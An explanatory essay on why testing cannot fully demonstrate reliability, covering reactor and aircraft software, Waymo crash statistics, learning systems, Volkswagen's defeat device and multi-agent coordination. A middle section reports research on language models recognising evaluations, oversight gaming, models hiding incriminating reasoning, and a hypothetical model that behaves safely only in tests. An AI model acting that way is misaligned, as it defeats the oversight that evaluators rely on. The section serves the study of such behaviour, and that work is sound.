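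It is feasible to run enough tests when the reliability target is modest. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) discusses the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. To show with 99 per cent confidence that the software fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, it must handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. For a target of once in 10,000, the number rises to 46,000, and engineers ran a test of that size after the station had received its licence.

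Littlewood also cites a result that he and Lorenzo Strigini published in 1993: after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer can claim only an even chance that it will run for another t₀. One way to derive it starts by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the plausibility of λ is proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours, e^(−λt), over those rates gives

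t₀ / (t₀ + t),

which is one half when t equals t₀. A thousand hours without a failure therefore supports a 90 per cent chance of only another 111 hours. To claim more, the observer needs some other reason to believe that the system is reliable.

### Life-critical software

Aircraft controls have much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the example of a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that Butler and Finelli doubt a project could usually afford more than ten copies. An estimate of the failure rate based on a single failure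 would also be extremely uncertain.

To try to save time, developers could test a program, repair the fault behind each failure, and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. The probability that one program failed on an input had dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

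Testing tends to expose the most troublesome faults first, so each one that remains is harder to find and less worth finding. In Littlewood's data from a command and control system, it took about twelve times as much testing to make the average time between failures 3.7 times as long. He also reports that in large IBM systems, roughly a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

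Any repair may also introduce a new fault. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last repair. Extra testing that uncovers a fault therefore improves the program but resets the count to zero.

All these calculations assume that the probability of failure stays constant. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that the problem is harder if it changes over time, because testers must then estimate a separate value for every moment of interest. Each estimate would require putting the system into a random state that it might be in by that moment and feeding it random inputs. They write that if the task is impossible with a constant probability, it is unrealistic to expect it to be possible with a changing one.

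### How many miles without a death?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study from the RAND Corporation, apply the same reasoning to automated vehicles. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet does no worse, it must drive without a death for

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

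The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

That distance is enough to show that the rate lies below a limit, but measuring the rate takes much more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet must record (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths to estimate the rate within 20 per cent of its true value. At the human rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. They conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone before release. Simulation can supply miles faster, but those miles are useful evidence only to the extent that the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

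### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo overcame the shortage of miles by carrying passengers. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million every quarter. The total has presumably since passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

But the total doesn't show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The figure of 275 million applies only to a record with no deaths and a benchmark covering every kind of American road. Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries and excludes freeways. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company does not yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately.

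The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. El Español reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. Waymo's rate amounts to about 182 crashes over 271.3 million miles, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15 per cent using Kalra and Paddock's method. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers.

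Waymo claims its cars have had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 55 crashes. That works out to roughly three crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true rate could be nearly three times the observed one, though still far below the human rate.

The human crash rate used for comparison is an estimate. Waymo starts from police-recorded crashes in the counties where it operates, then adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Location affects the human rate more than this correction does. In Waymo's figures to March 2026, the human rate is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix. The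 reduction is therefore 90 per cent in San Francisco and 72 per cent in Phoenix, although Waymo's own rates in the two cities differ little.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American car insurers, supports the general conclusion. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even trivial contacts, so the researchers had to judge which crashes a human driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes by driverless Waymo cars, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Clubic reports an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, however, Waymo's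 overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate.

Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* rightly treats the IIHS study as support for Waymo's newer numbers but not as a check on them, because the study covers less than a fifth of the miles. It also repeats two of Waymo's caveats, that it rarely snows where the cars operate and that the comparison does not account for the time of day.

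Other criticism concerns the comparison with the average human driver, who may be distracted or in an old car. Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) suggest that the gap mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. That is a fair objection to the claim that Waymo drives better than a careful person in a new car, but not to the claim that its cars have replaced more dangerous driving. Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a crash is less likely to count as an injury crash when one of the vehicles has nobody in it. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger.

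According to Infobae, Philip Koopman, who asked about earthquakes after the power cut, has also argued that aggregate statistics can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. The recalls partly support him. Waymo knew of no collisions from the school-bus defect and reported none from the closed freeway lanes, so neither problem would have changed its injury rate. Cars that block an ambulance without touching it wouldn't change the rate either. A system can have an excellent average and still have serious defects that appear only in rare situations, or that have caused no injuries so far through luck.

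The miles also come from many versions of the software, and under Littlewood's cautious rule, each update restarts the count. A version used for one quarter would accumulate about 50 million miles. Even with no deaths, this would show only that its death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human average. One quarter is enough to show a difference in injuries, however, because Waymo's rate would produce about 34 injury crashes in that distance, compared with 188 for human drivers. The case for fewer injuries therefore doesn't depend on combining years of miles from different versions.

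Mileage is least informative about events that affect the whole fleet together. The rule of three assumes that each mile is a separate trial, but a citywide power cut tests every car in the city at once. Evidence about that kind of failure depends on how many large power cuts the fleet has been through, and 271 million miles may include very few.

### Why most software works anyway

Nobody tests ordinary software exhaustively either, and most of it works. The IBM data help explain why. If a third of a program's faults each appear only once in 5,000 years, the program can contain many of them and rarely trouble anybody. Most software also has modest reliability targets. A word processor that crashes once a month is annoying, but its users report the fault so developers can fix it.

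Some very reliable systems do exist. Littlewood points to civil aircraft whose service records have borne out the claims engineers made about them before they flew. He separates the reliability a system achieves from the reliability anyone can demonstrate before release, and he is pessimistic only about the second. However, a service record comes from a particular environment. Littlewood writes that "reliability" is always short for reliability in some environment, and that he had no method for predicting it in one environment from tests in another. The sceptic's ordinary software gained its reputation for reliability under conditions that mostly stayed the same.

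Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability is still worth quantifying. He imagines a safety system that fails if component C fails, or if software A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails with probability 10⁻² and C with probability 10⁻⁵. Engineers who cannot measure A sometimes assign it an absurdly small failure probability, such as 10⁻³¹, and then spend their effort on C. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for A, and A and B fail independently, they fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, which is ten times the risk from C. Even a rough estimate of the software's reliability would direct the engineers' effort to the larger risk.

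Such estimates are sometimes feasible. Ashmore's team ran 320 test cases a second on each processor core, including checking the answers. A program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and a 32-core machine running at that speed can test them all in less than a day. One core could test all 9,608 inputs of the junction rule in 30 seconds. For software with too many inputs to test them all, 4.61 million random tests without a failure support the claim, with 99 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is at most one in a million. If a program's only job is to trigger a shutdown, engineers may be able to test every input that should trigger it, even when they cannot test all the others.

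A suitable design can also reduce what the tests have to show. Sizewell B backs up its 100,000 lines of shutdown software with a much simpler hard-wired system. Littlewood supposes that engineers could show that the software fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, and could argue that the simple system has at most a 1 per cent chance of containing any design fault. If the software failing and the simple system containing a fault are independent, the pair fails no more than once in a million demands, a claim that would otherwise take 4.6 million failure-free demands to support.

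For software that runs continuously, Ashmore's argument requires 4.61 million hours of testing instead of 4.61 million tests, or about 526 years on one machine. It also assumes that test inputs occur in the same proportions as in use and that the requirements are right. He leaves out interactions between software and people, which a vehicle at a junction cannot avoid, although a shutdown program largely can.

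## Does a test result still hold after the system adapts?

The rule of three assumes that a system is equally likely to fail on every run. A software update breaks that assumption once, on a date the developer knows, but a system that learns from experience can break it after every input. Even a system that never changes can make the result misleading if it recognises tests and behaves differently during them than in use.

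| What changes the behaviour | Example at the junction | What earlier passes still show |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between designed modes | The vehicle allows longer stopping distances in rain | How the vehicle behaves in the modes that the tester ran |
| Learning in use | The vehicle adjusts its own rule for amber lights | How it behaved with the experience it had at the time |
| A declared software update | The company installs a new version overnight | How the old version behaves |
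| Recognising a test | The vehicle brakes earlier when it detects a test track | How it behaves in tests |

Adaptation is easiest to deal with when a system switches between designed modes. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems*, describes software with a managed part that does the work and a managing part that monitors it and selects a new configuration from a set of options when conditions change. If engineers know all the options before release, they can test each one. Updates can do more damage. New prediction software sent Waymo's cars past school buses, for example, but the company at least knows when it has a new system and can plan what to retest. It gets no such notice when a system learns in use or recognises a test.

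### The same input, a different answer

The original junction rule's command depends only on the current input, so y = f(x). If the rule learns, its command at step n can depend on every input it has received:

yₙ = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

A version of the system could learn from stops it classifies as unnecessary. At first, it proceeds on amber if the distance is under 25 metres and there is no cross traffic. Each time it stops at an amber light in the middle band and no cross traffic appears, it raises that limit by one metre. A tester supplies an amber light at 30 metres with no cross traffic, expects "stop", and records a pass. Once the system has raised the limit six times, to 31 metres, the same input produces "proceed".

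The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With 24 input classes, there are 576 histories of two steps and 24¹⁰, or about 6.3 × 10¹³, of ten steps. Ashmore's team ran 320 tests a second on one processor core. At that rate, trying every ten-step history would take about 6,300 years, even if a whole history took no longer than a single test.

An adaptive system can seem unpredictable to a tester even when nothing in its learning rule is random. Schumann and Taramarcaz explain why in *Towards Systematic Testing of Complex Interacting Systems*. A conventional program returns to its initial state before each new sequence of inputs, so its possible runs form a tree whose branches a tester can explore or sample. An adaptive system never returns to its initial state, so its branches continue without end. A tester who knew the system's full history could work out the next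 output, but one who knows only the current input sees the same input produce different outputs at different times. Engineers designing the system don't know which history it will have.

Repeating a test on new copies of a system can miss failures that depend on the system's history. If a rule failed at random on one amber light in 100, 300 tests would very probably expose the fault. But suppose a tester gives 300 new copies of the learning rule the 30-metre test once each. All 300 pass, and the tester concludes from the rule of three that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, even though every copy will fail that test after its sixth unnecessary stop.

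### Tests that change the system

If the tester instead repeats the 30-metre test on a single copy, the rule returns "stop" six times and "proceed" on the seventh run, because the earlier runs supplied the experience that changed it. The order of the tests also affects the result. If the tester first runs six amber lights at 50 metres, the rule fails the 30-metre test on the first attempt.

Resetting the rule before each test makes the results repeatable, but it also erases the effects of experience that the tester wants to study, so the results describe a vehicle that has not yet adapted.

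Testers learn more if they save the state of a vehicle that has been in service and start every test from a fresh copy. The tests then show how that vehicle would have behaved on the day they copied it. However, if each of Waymo's 4,488 cars learned separately, testers would soon have 4,488 different systems to examine. They can also restore only what they can save, which includes the learned limit for amber lights but not the wear on brake pads or a database that another company runs.

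Developers can avoid the problem by switching learning off before release. Schumann and Taramarcaz note that developers of most machine-learning applications do this and expect the same input to give the same result from then on. But the software then loses the benefits of learning while in use. Software that looks for abnormal traffic on a computer network, for example, has to learn what is normal on that particular network.

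Freezing a design is especially limiting on a long space mission. In *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) observe that engineers normally freeze a spacecraft's design before launch and use what it discovers to design the next one. That worked for Mars, which is six to eight months away, but a journey to Saturn's moons takes about ten years. Ono and colleagues propose spacecraft whose design keeps changing during the mission, and accept that discrete tests cannot directly verify a spacecraft's ability to adapt.

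### Microsoft's Tay

A well-known example of harmful learning after release is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay adapted to its conversations and posted increasingly racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Microsoft had stress-tested it and tried it with varied groups of users before release, but many people on Twitter were trying to corrupt it, which the earlier users presumably were not.

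Schumann and Taramarcaz cite the chatbot Tay as a case where the fault came from the inputs the system received in use, not from its original learning program. However, users could also tell Tay to repeat their words, so some of the offensive messages were copies, which makes it hard to know how much Tay had learned.

Schumann and Taramarcaz put Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which favoured men, in the same category. That comparison is weaker, because the tool learned from records of former applicants before anyone used it, so a test of the trained tool could have revealed the bias. Testers could not have found Tay's later behaviour on the day of its release, because Tay had not yet learned it. They could only have tested how susceptible Tay was to learning it, by letting hostile users talk to a copy.

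### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

A system can also defeat a test without learning anything. American regulators test a car's emissions in a laboratory by running the car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen a notice of violation alleging that the company's software circumvented the emissions standards. The notice covered four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

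The notice listed the cues the software used to identify a test, including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. A car on rollers follows a known pattern of speeds while its steering wheel hardly moves, a combination that is very unlikely on a road.

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that Volkswagen's software turned on the full emissions controls only during the test and made them less effective in all normal driving. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level on the road.

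The laboratory measurements of emissions from Volkswagen cars were accurate, and repeating them would have produced more passes. Regulators use a fixed schedule so that they can compare cars fairly, but the fixed schedule also made the test easy for the cars' software to recognise. The discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions emerged after researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars on real roads, where the cues that identified the test were missing.

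### When an AI model recognises a test

Volkswagen deliberately wrote software that switched modes during emissions tests, but a language model, which learns to produce text from examples, can learn to recognise tests without anyone designing it to. *Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers measure it by asking the model, reading its written reasoning, or examining its internal activity, and these methods often give different results.

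*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether models can tell evaluations from real use. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether the conversation probably came from a test suite or from a product in use. The model's score for the transcript is the share of its answers that point to an evaluation.

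The summary measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

Even an imperfect ability to recognise tests could badly distort their results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model classifies 80 per cent of tests and 15 per cent of real conversations as tests, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83. If it refuses dangerous requests when it classifies the conversation as a test and complies otherwise, it will comply in 20 per cent of tests but in 85 per cent of real conversations.

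The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked. It does not show whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer, so it is not evidence that any model behaves like this. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. But a model could hide its ability by answering dishonestly, and they did not test for this. Poorly chosen questions can also make a model look less aware than it is. Using the same questions for every model, as an earlier benchmark did, lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08.

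In a separate experiment, six models rated how closely real conversations resembled real use. Which model had written the conversation explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. All six rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, mainly because of its style. Some of what looks like recognising a test may therefore be a reaction to the style of the model that wrote the transcript. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from any company's actual traffic.

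The earlier benchmark, which Needham and others published in 2025, had a top AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work. Because the benchmarks used different transcripts and questions, the increase from 0.83 to 0.89 does not reliably measure how much models have improved.

### What models write about tests

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can count how often it mentions a test. Li and colleagues give two figures from 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found such mentions in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures come from different tests, so they don't show which model was more aware of being tested.

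High rates of test awareness have led evaluators to withhold results. Anthropic did not publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests used many variants of three extreme scenarios, in which the model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that Haiku often stated it was in a test, so the company did not trust its behaviour to be representative of real situations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for the same reason.

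These counts miss any awareness that a model doesn't put into words, so a falling rate doesn't show that awareness has fallen. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, states that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If Astra also mentioned tests less often, it might be less aware of them or just less open about them.

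OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It reserves *oversight gaming* for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. Only oversight gaming makes the result misleading, because a model may think about how it will be graded and still do the task honestly.

Different measures can also give opposite results for the same model. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi notes that Anthropic found more stated awareness in this model than in its recent predecessors, while data from Petri, the company's automated auditing tool, showed the reverse. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

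### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text, don't have to rely on what it writes. Heidari and colleagues gave six openly available models 16 pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair, they told the model it was talking to a real user, and in the other, to an AI evaluator. The average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of prompt gave them a direction along which they could place any new prompt, from more like real use to more like a test.

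They tried this on ordinary conversations and questions from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer of each model, the AUROC was above 0.7. Randomly chosen directions did not work as well, so the result is not a generic property of the models' activity. But the benchmark questions also differ from ordinary conversations in topic and style, and the direction might partly reflect those differences.

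A separate model, used as a judge, found no stated awareness of being tested in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers. The internal signal also poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model.

Heidari and colleagues could compare versions of two of the models from successive stages of training. The internal signal was already present in the base models, grew stronger when developers trained the models on example answers, and then remained stable. Stated awareness in the larger model rose from under 1 per cent of answers to 6.1 per cent by the final stage. A measurement taken early in training would therefore have been a misleading guide to the finished model.

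Researchers can test whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing the internal signal for that awareness. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and, in a passage Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reported modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, and limited effects elsewhere. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. But Anthropic also suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would do the same with real users, and suppressing the signal would make it behave worse without showing how it normally behaves.

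Anthropic obtained a similar result with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the company's report, internal methods detected awareness of being tested in about 29 per cent of audit scenarios. Even with the signal suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. The notes treat behaviour in the other 71 per cent of scenarios as more reliable evidence. That is reasonable if the methods detect most of the awareness, but those scenarios may be the ones that put the least pressure on the model.

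Anthropic describes "concerning hints" that Claude Opus 4.8 recognises when it is being tested, with only modest effects on its behaviour. These results don't support the claim that leading models behave well only because they recognise tests, but they also don't rule out larger effects in untested situations. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests of Astra does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

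### Testing a larger but fixed system

Engineers have tested programs with memory for decades, so there is an obvious reply to the problem of history: treat the memory as another input. If s is the system's state, then

(y, s′) = F(s, x),

where s′ is the state after the input. F never changes, even though the response to x does.

This works very well for the learning junction rule if its limit for amber lights cannot go above 40 metres. The limit then has 16 possible values, from 25 to 40. Testing all 9,608 inputs with each value takes 153,728 tests, which one core could run in eight minutes. If every test produces the right command and the right next state, the rule will be correct at every step of every history, however long. The 6.3 × 10¹³ histories don't need separate tests, because the rule's state depends only on the number of unnecessary stops, and further stops don't change it once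 the limit reaches its maximum.

Someone still has to decide which action is right in each state. If the specification allows the limit to reach 40 metres, "proceed" at 39 metres will pass. But a vehicle at 36 kilometres an hour takes 3.9 seconds to cover that distance, so if the amber light lasts three seconds, it will cross the line on red. To prevent this, the developer would have to cap the limit at 30 metres. Bounding what the system can learn is therefore useful even before testing, because the developer has to justify the bound.

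The method becomes less practical as the system learns more. Ten settings with 16 possible values each have about 1.1 trillion combinations. Covering arrays could reduce the number of tests, but if learning changes a language model's billions of parameters, nobody can list the states. Mahdavi Hezavehi notes that even in self-adaptive software, the set of available configurations may grow over time.

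Ono and colleagues suggest specifying a spacecraft's adaptability through a varied set of scenarios, each with a trigger for change, a starting state and the result engineers want. They assume that a system able to adapt in enough of these scenarios will probably adapt in related ones that nobody anticipated. This assumption is the uniformity hypothesis applied to scenarios, and it needs the same kind of justification.

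Testers must also know that a state exists and be able to put the system into it. Volkswagen's software had only two modes, but tests on the standard schedule always triggered the clean one. Testers who suppress a language model's evaluation awareness are trying to make it behave as it would outside a test. According to Zvi, doing this to Opus 4.6 reduced what the model wrote about tests but seems to have had little effect on its unstated awareness, so the testers could not be sure that they had succeeded.

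## What changes when other agents respond to the system?

In every test of the junction rule so far, cross traffic has been a fixed "yes" or "no". Engineers can make it more realistic by recording traffic on a real road and replaying it to new software. The replayed cars move as people actually drove them, but they cannot react to anything the new software does.

Suppose a recording shows a car driving through the junction at a steady speed while another driver waits in the side road. Engineers replay the recording to test a new version of the software that slows down before every junction. The recorded driver still waits, so the car crosses safely and the test passes. On the road, the same driver might pull out when the car slows. Replay can also fail good software. Suppose the recorded driver instead pulled out just after the original car had passed. If the new version reaches the junction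 a second later, the two cars will collide in the replay, although a real driver would have seen the car coming and waited.

Replay is still a sound way to test whether the cameras detect the waiting car. It becomes a misleading test of driving once the vehicle does something that the original car did not do and that another driver would have noticed.

### One entry in a table

An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed. Let a be the policy of the system under test and b the policy of the other agent. Then

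U(a, b)

is the average score when the two act together. The possible pairs form a table, with a row for each a and a column for each b, and a test with one partner measures one entry.

Suppose automated vehicles from two companies meet at right angles at a traffic signal that has lost power. One company's vehicles give way to traffic from the right, and the other's give way to traffic from the left. The table shows how often the two vehicles cross safely, one after the other.

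| | Other vehicle gives way to the right | Other vehicle gives way to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle gives way to the right | 100% | 0% |
| Vehicle gives way to the left | 0% | 100% |

When the two vehicles follow different policies, they either both wait or both go, depending on which vehicle is on which side. Each company could run a million tests with copies of its own vehicle and get a perfect score, because every test would pair the company's policy with itself.

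The *self-play* score is the average score of agents with the partners they trained with, and the *cross-play* score is their average with partners that trained separately. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) expresses these as the averages of the table's diagonal and off-diagonal entries.

### Two pricing programs

Two agents can also cause trouble when neither has trained with anybody and each follows a one-line rule. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for more than a million dollars each. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the prices and worked out the rules behind them, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

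Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen guesses that profnath owned a copy and wanted to offer the lowest price by a small amount. He suspects that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract orders, and needed a higher price to cover the cost of first buying the book elsewhere.

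Either rule would pass a test against a fixed price. If the competitor charges $100, profnath's rule gives $99.83 and bordeebook's gives $127.06, just as their owners presumably intended. Together, the rules multiply the price in every round by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

A copy that starts at $100 passes $23 million after 52 rounds. The real prices followed the formula closely. Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57 early on and a peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, an increase equal to eight rounds of growth. The next day, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reported the episode a week later.

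Because profnath undercut bordeebook by 0.17 per cent, any bordeebook markup of more than about 0.17 per cent would have made prices climb. A tester who uses a fixed competitor's price cannot see this, because the growth appears only when each program responds to the other's changing price. Eisen points out that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. A price ceiling in either one would have stopped the increase.

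### Partners that trained elsewhere

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. They use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about colours and numbers, and can score up to 25 points by playing the cards in order. Players who know each other develop conventions, so a hint can mean more than it literally states.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with one of the best methods of the time, varying the network design and the random starting point. Each agent learned by playing with itself, and the researchers then paired it with every other agent for 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with themselves and 2.52 when playing with each other.

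Hanabi agents from separate training runs had invented incompatible codes. In one pair, an agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read it as "play your second card". The rules don't favour one colour over another, so each training run had settled on its own code by chance.

Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called *other-play*. During training, the program shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player, so a convention that depends on a particular colour stops working. They illustrate the idea with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn its payoff only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. A program trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with itself, but a stranger trained the same way has only a one-in-nine chance of having chosen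 the same lever. A program trained by other-play chooses the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that two strangers can both single out.

In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Training agents to predict which cards were playable raised it to 17.65, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.07. The self-play scores of all four methods were between 23.93 and 24.09, so a developer who tested agents only with their training partners would have seen almost no difference between the best method and the worst.

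Cross-play with similar agents was a poor guide to play with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but averaged 9.15 with people, and 85 per cent of those games ended early after too many mistakes. The other-play agent averaged 15.75 with people, and 45 per cent of its games ended early. The players were not experts, so some of the lost points must reflect ordinary human errors, but both agents faced the same decks.

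Newer work supports cross-play for a narrower purpose. Wolski and colleagues tested whether agents would still coordinate if different teams programmed the same training method in slightly different ways. They wrote 22 variants of other-play for another cooperative game, Yokai, and trained eight agents with each. They kept the 11 variants that played well enough with themselves. Agents from the same variant scored 4.89 together on average, and agents from different variants scored 4.85, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, one team wrote all the variants and tested them in only one game. They also assumed that everyone had agreed on a training method, which a human partner has not done.

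In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) called coordination with people in Hanabi a significant open challenge. They trained stand-ins for human players on a large set of human games, then kept the stand-ins on their own server and released only 3,079 games to developers. The stand-ins are therefore *held-out partners*, agents that the system under test did not encounter during its development.

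### Cooking with people

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses its own version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. To play well, they have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way.

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split the recordings into two sets. They used one set to build a model that imitated human players, and they trained another kind of agent with that model. They first tested the agents with a second imitation model, built from the other set. The agents trained without human data did very well with each other and far worse with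 the second model.

Sixty people then each played with one agent in five kitchens. The agent with human data scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the remaining two. The difference between types of agent was statistically significant (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), but smaller than in the simulation.

The likely reason, according to Carroll and colleagues, is that people adapted. One self-play agent always delivered soup by the same route, even when somebody was in the way. People learned to move aside, but the imitation model couldn't. Testing with the fixed partner therefore made the self-play agents look worse than they were with real people, an error like the false collision in the replayed traffic.

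In 2019, Carroll and colleagues also suggested that training an agent in many different kitchens might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that this helps but may not be enough. In a simpler game, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. An agent trained with itself in many layouts handled new layouts well but did worse with a new partner. When both the layout and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners in varied layouts.

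Zhang and colleagues also tested their agents in Overcooked, where 73 people played with each of six agents in two kitchens. The agent trained with varied partners and layouts had the highest average score, although four of the others had trained in those kitchens and it had not. The agents trained in a single kitchen, whose earlier scores came from playing with one partner there, failed almost completely in 100 further kitchens that were new to all the agents.

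### Opponents that look for weaknesses

Programs trained by self-play have beaten human champions at Go and other competitive games, although human opponents are just as unfamiliar to them as human partners. Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to explain why unfamiliar humans cause more trouble as partners. In a competitive game, a program plans for its opponent's best reply, which would leave it with 3 points, and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the program chooses a move that could earn both players 8 points if its partner plays well, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

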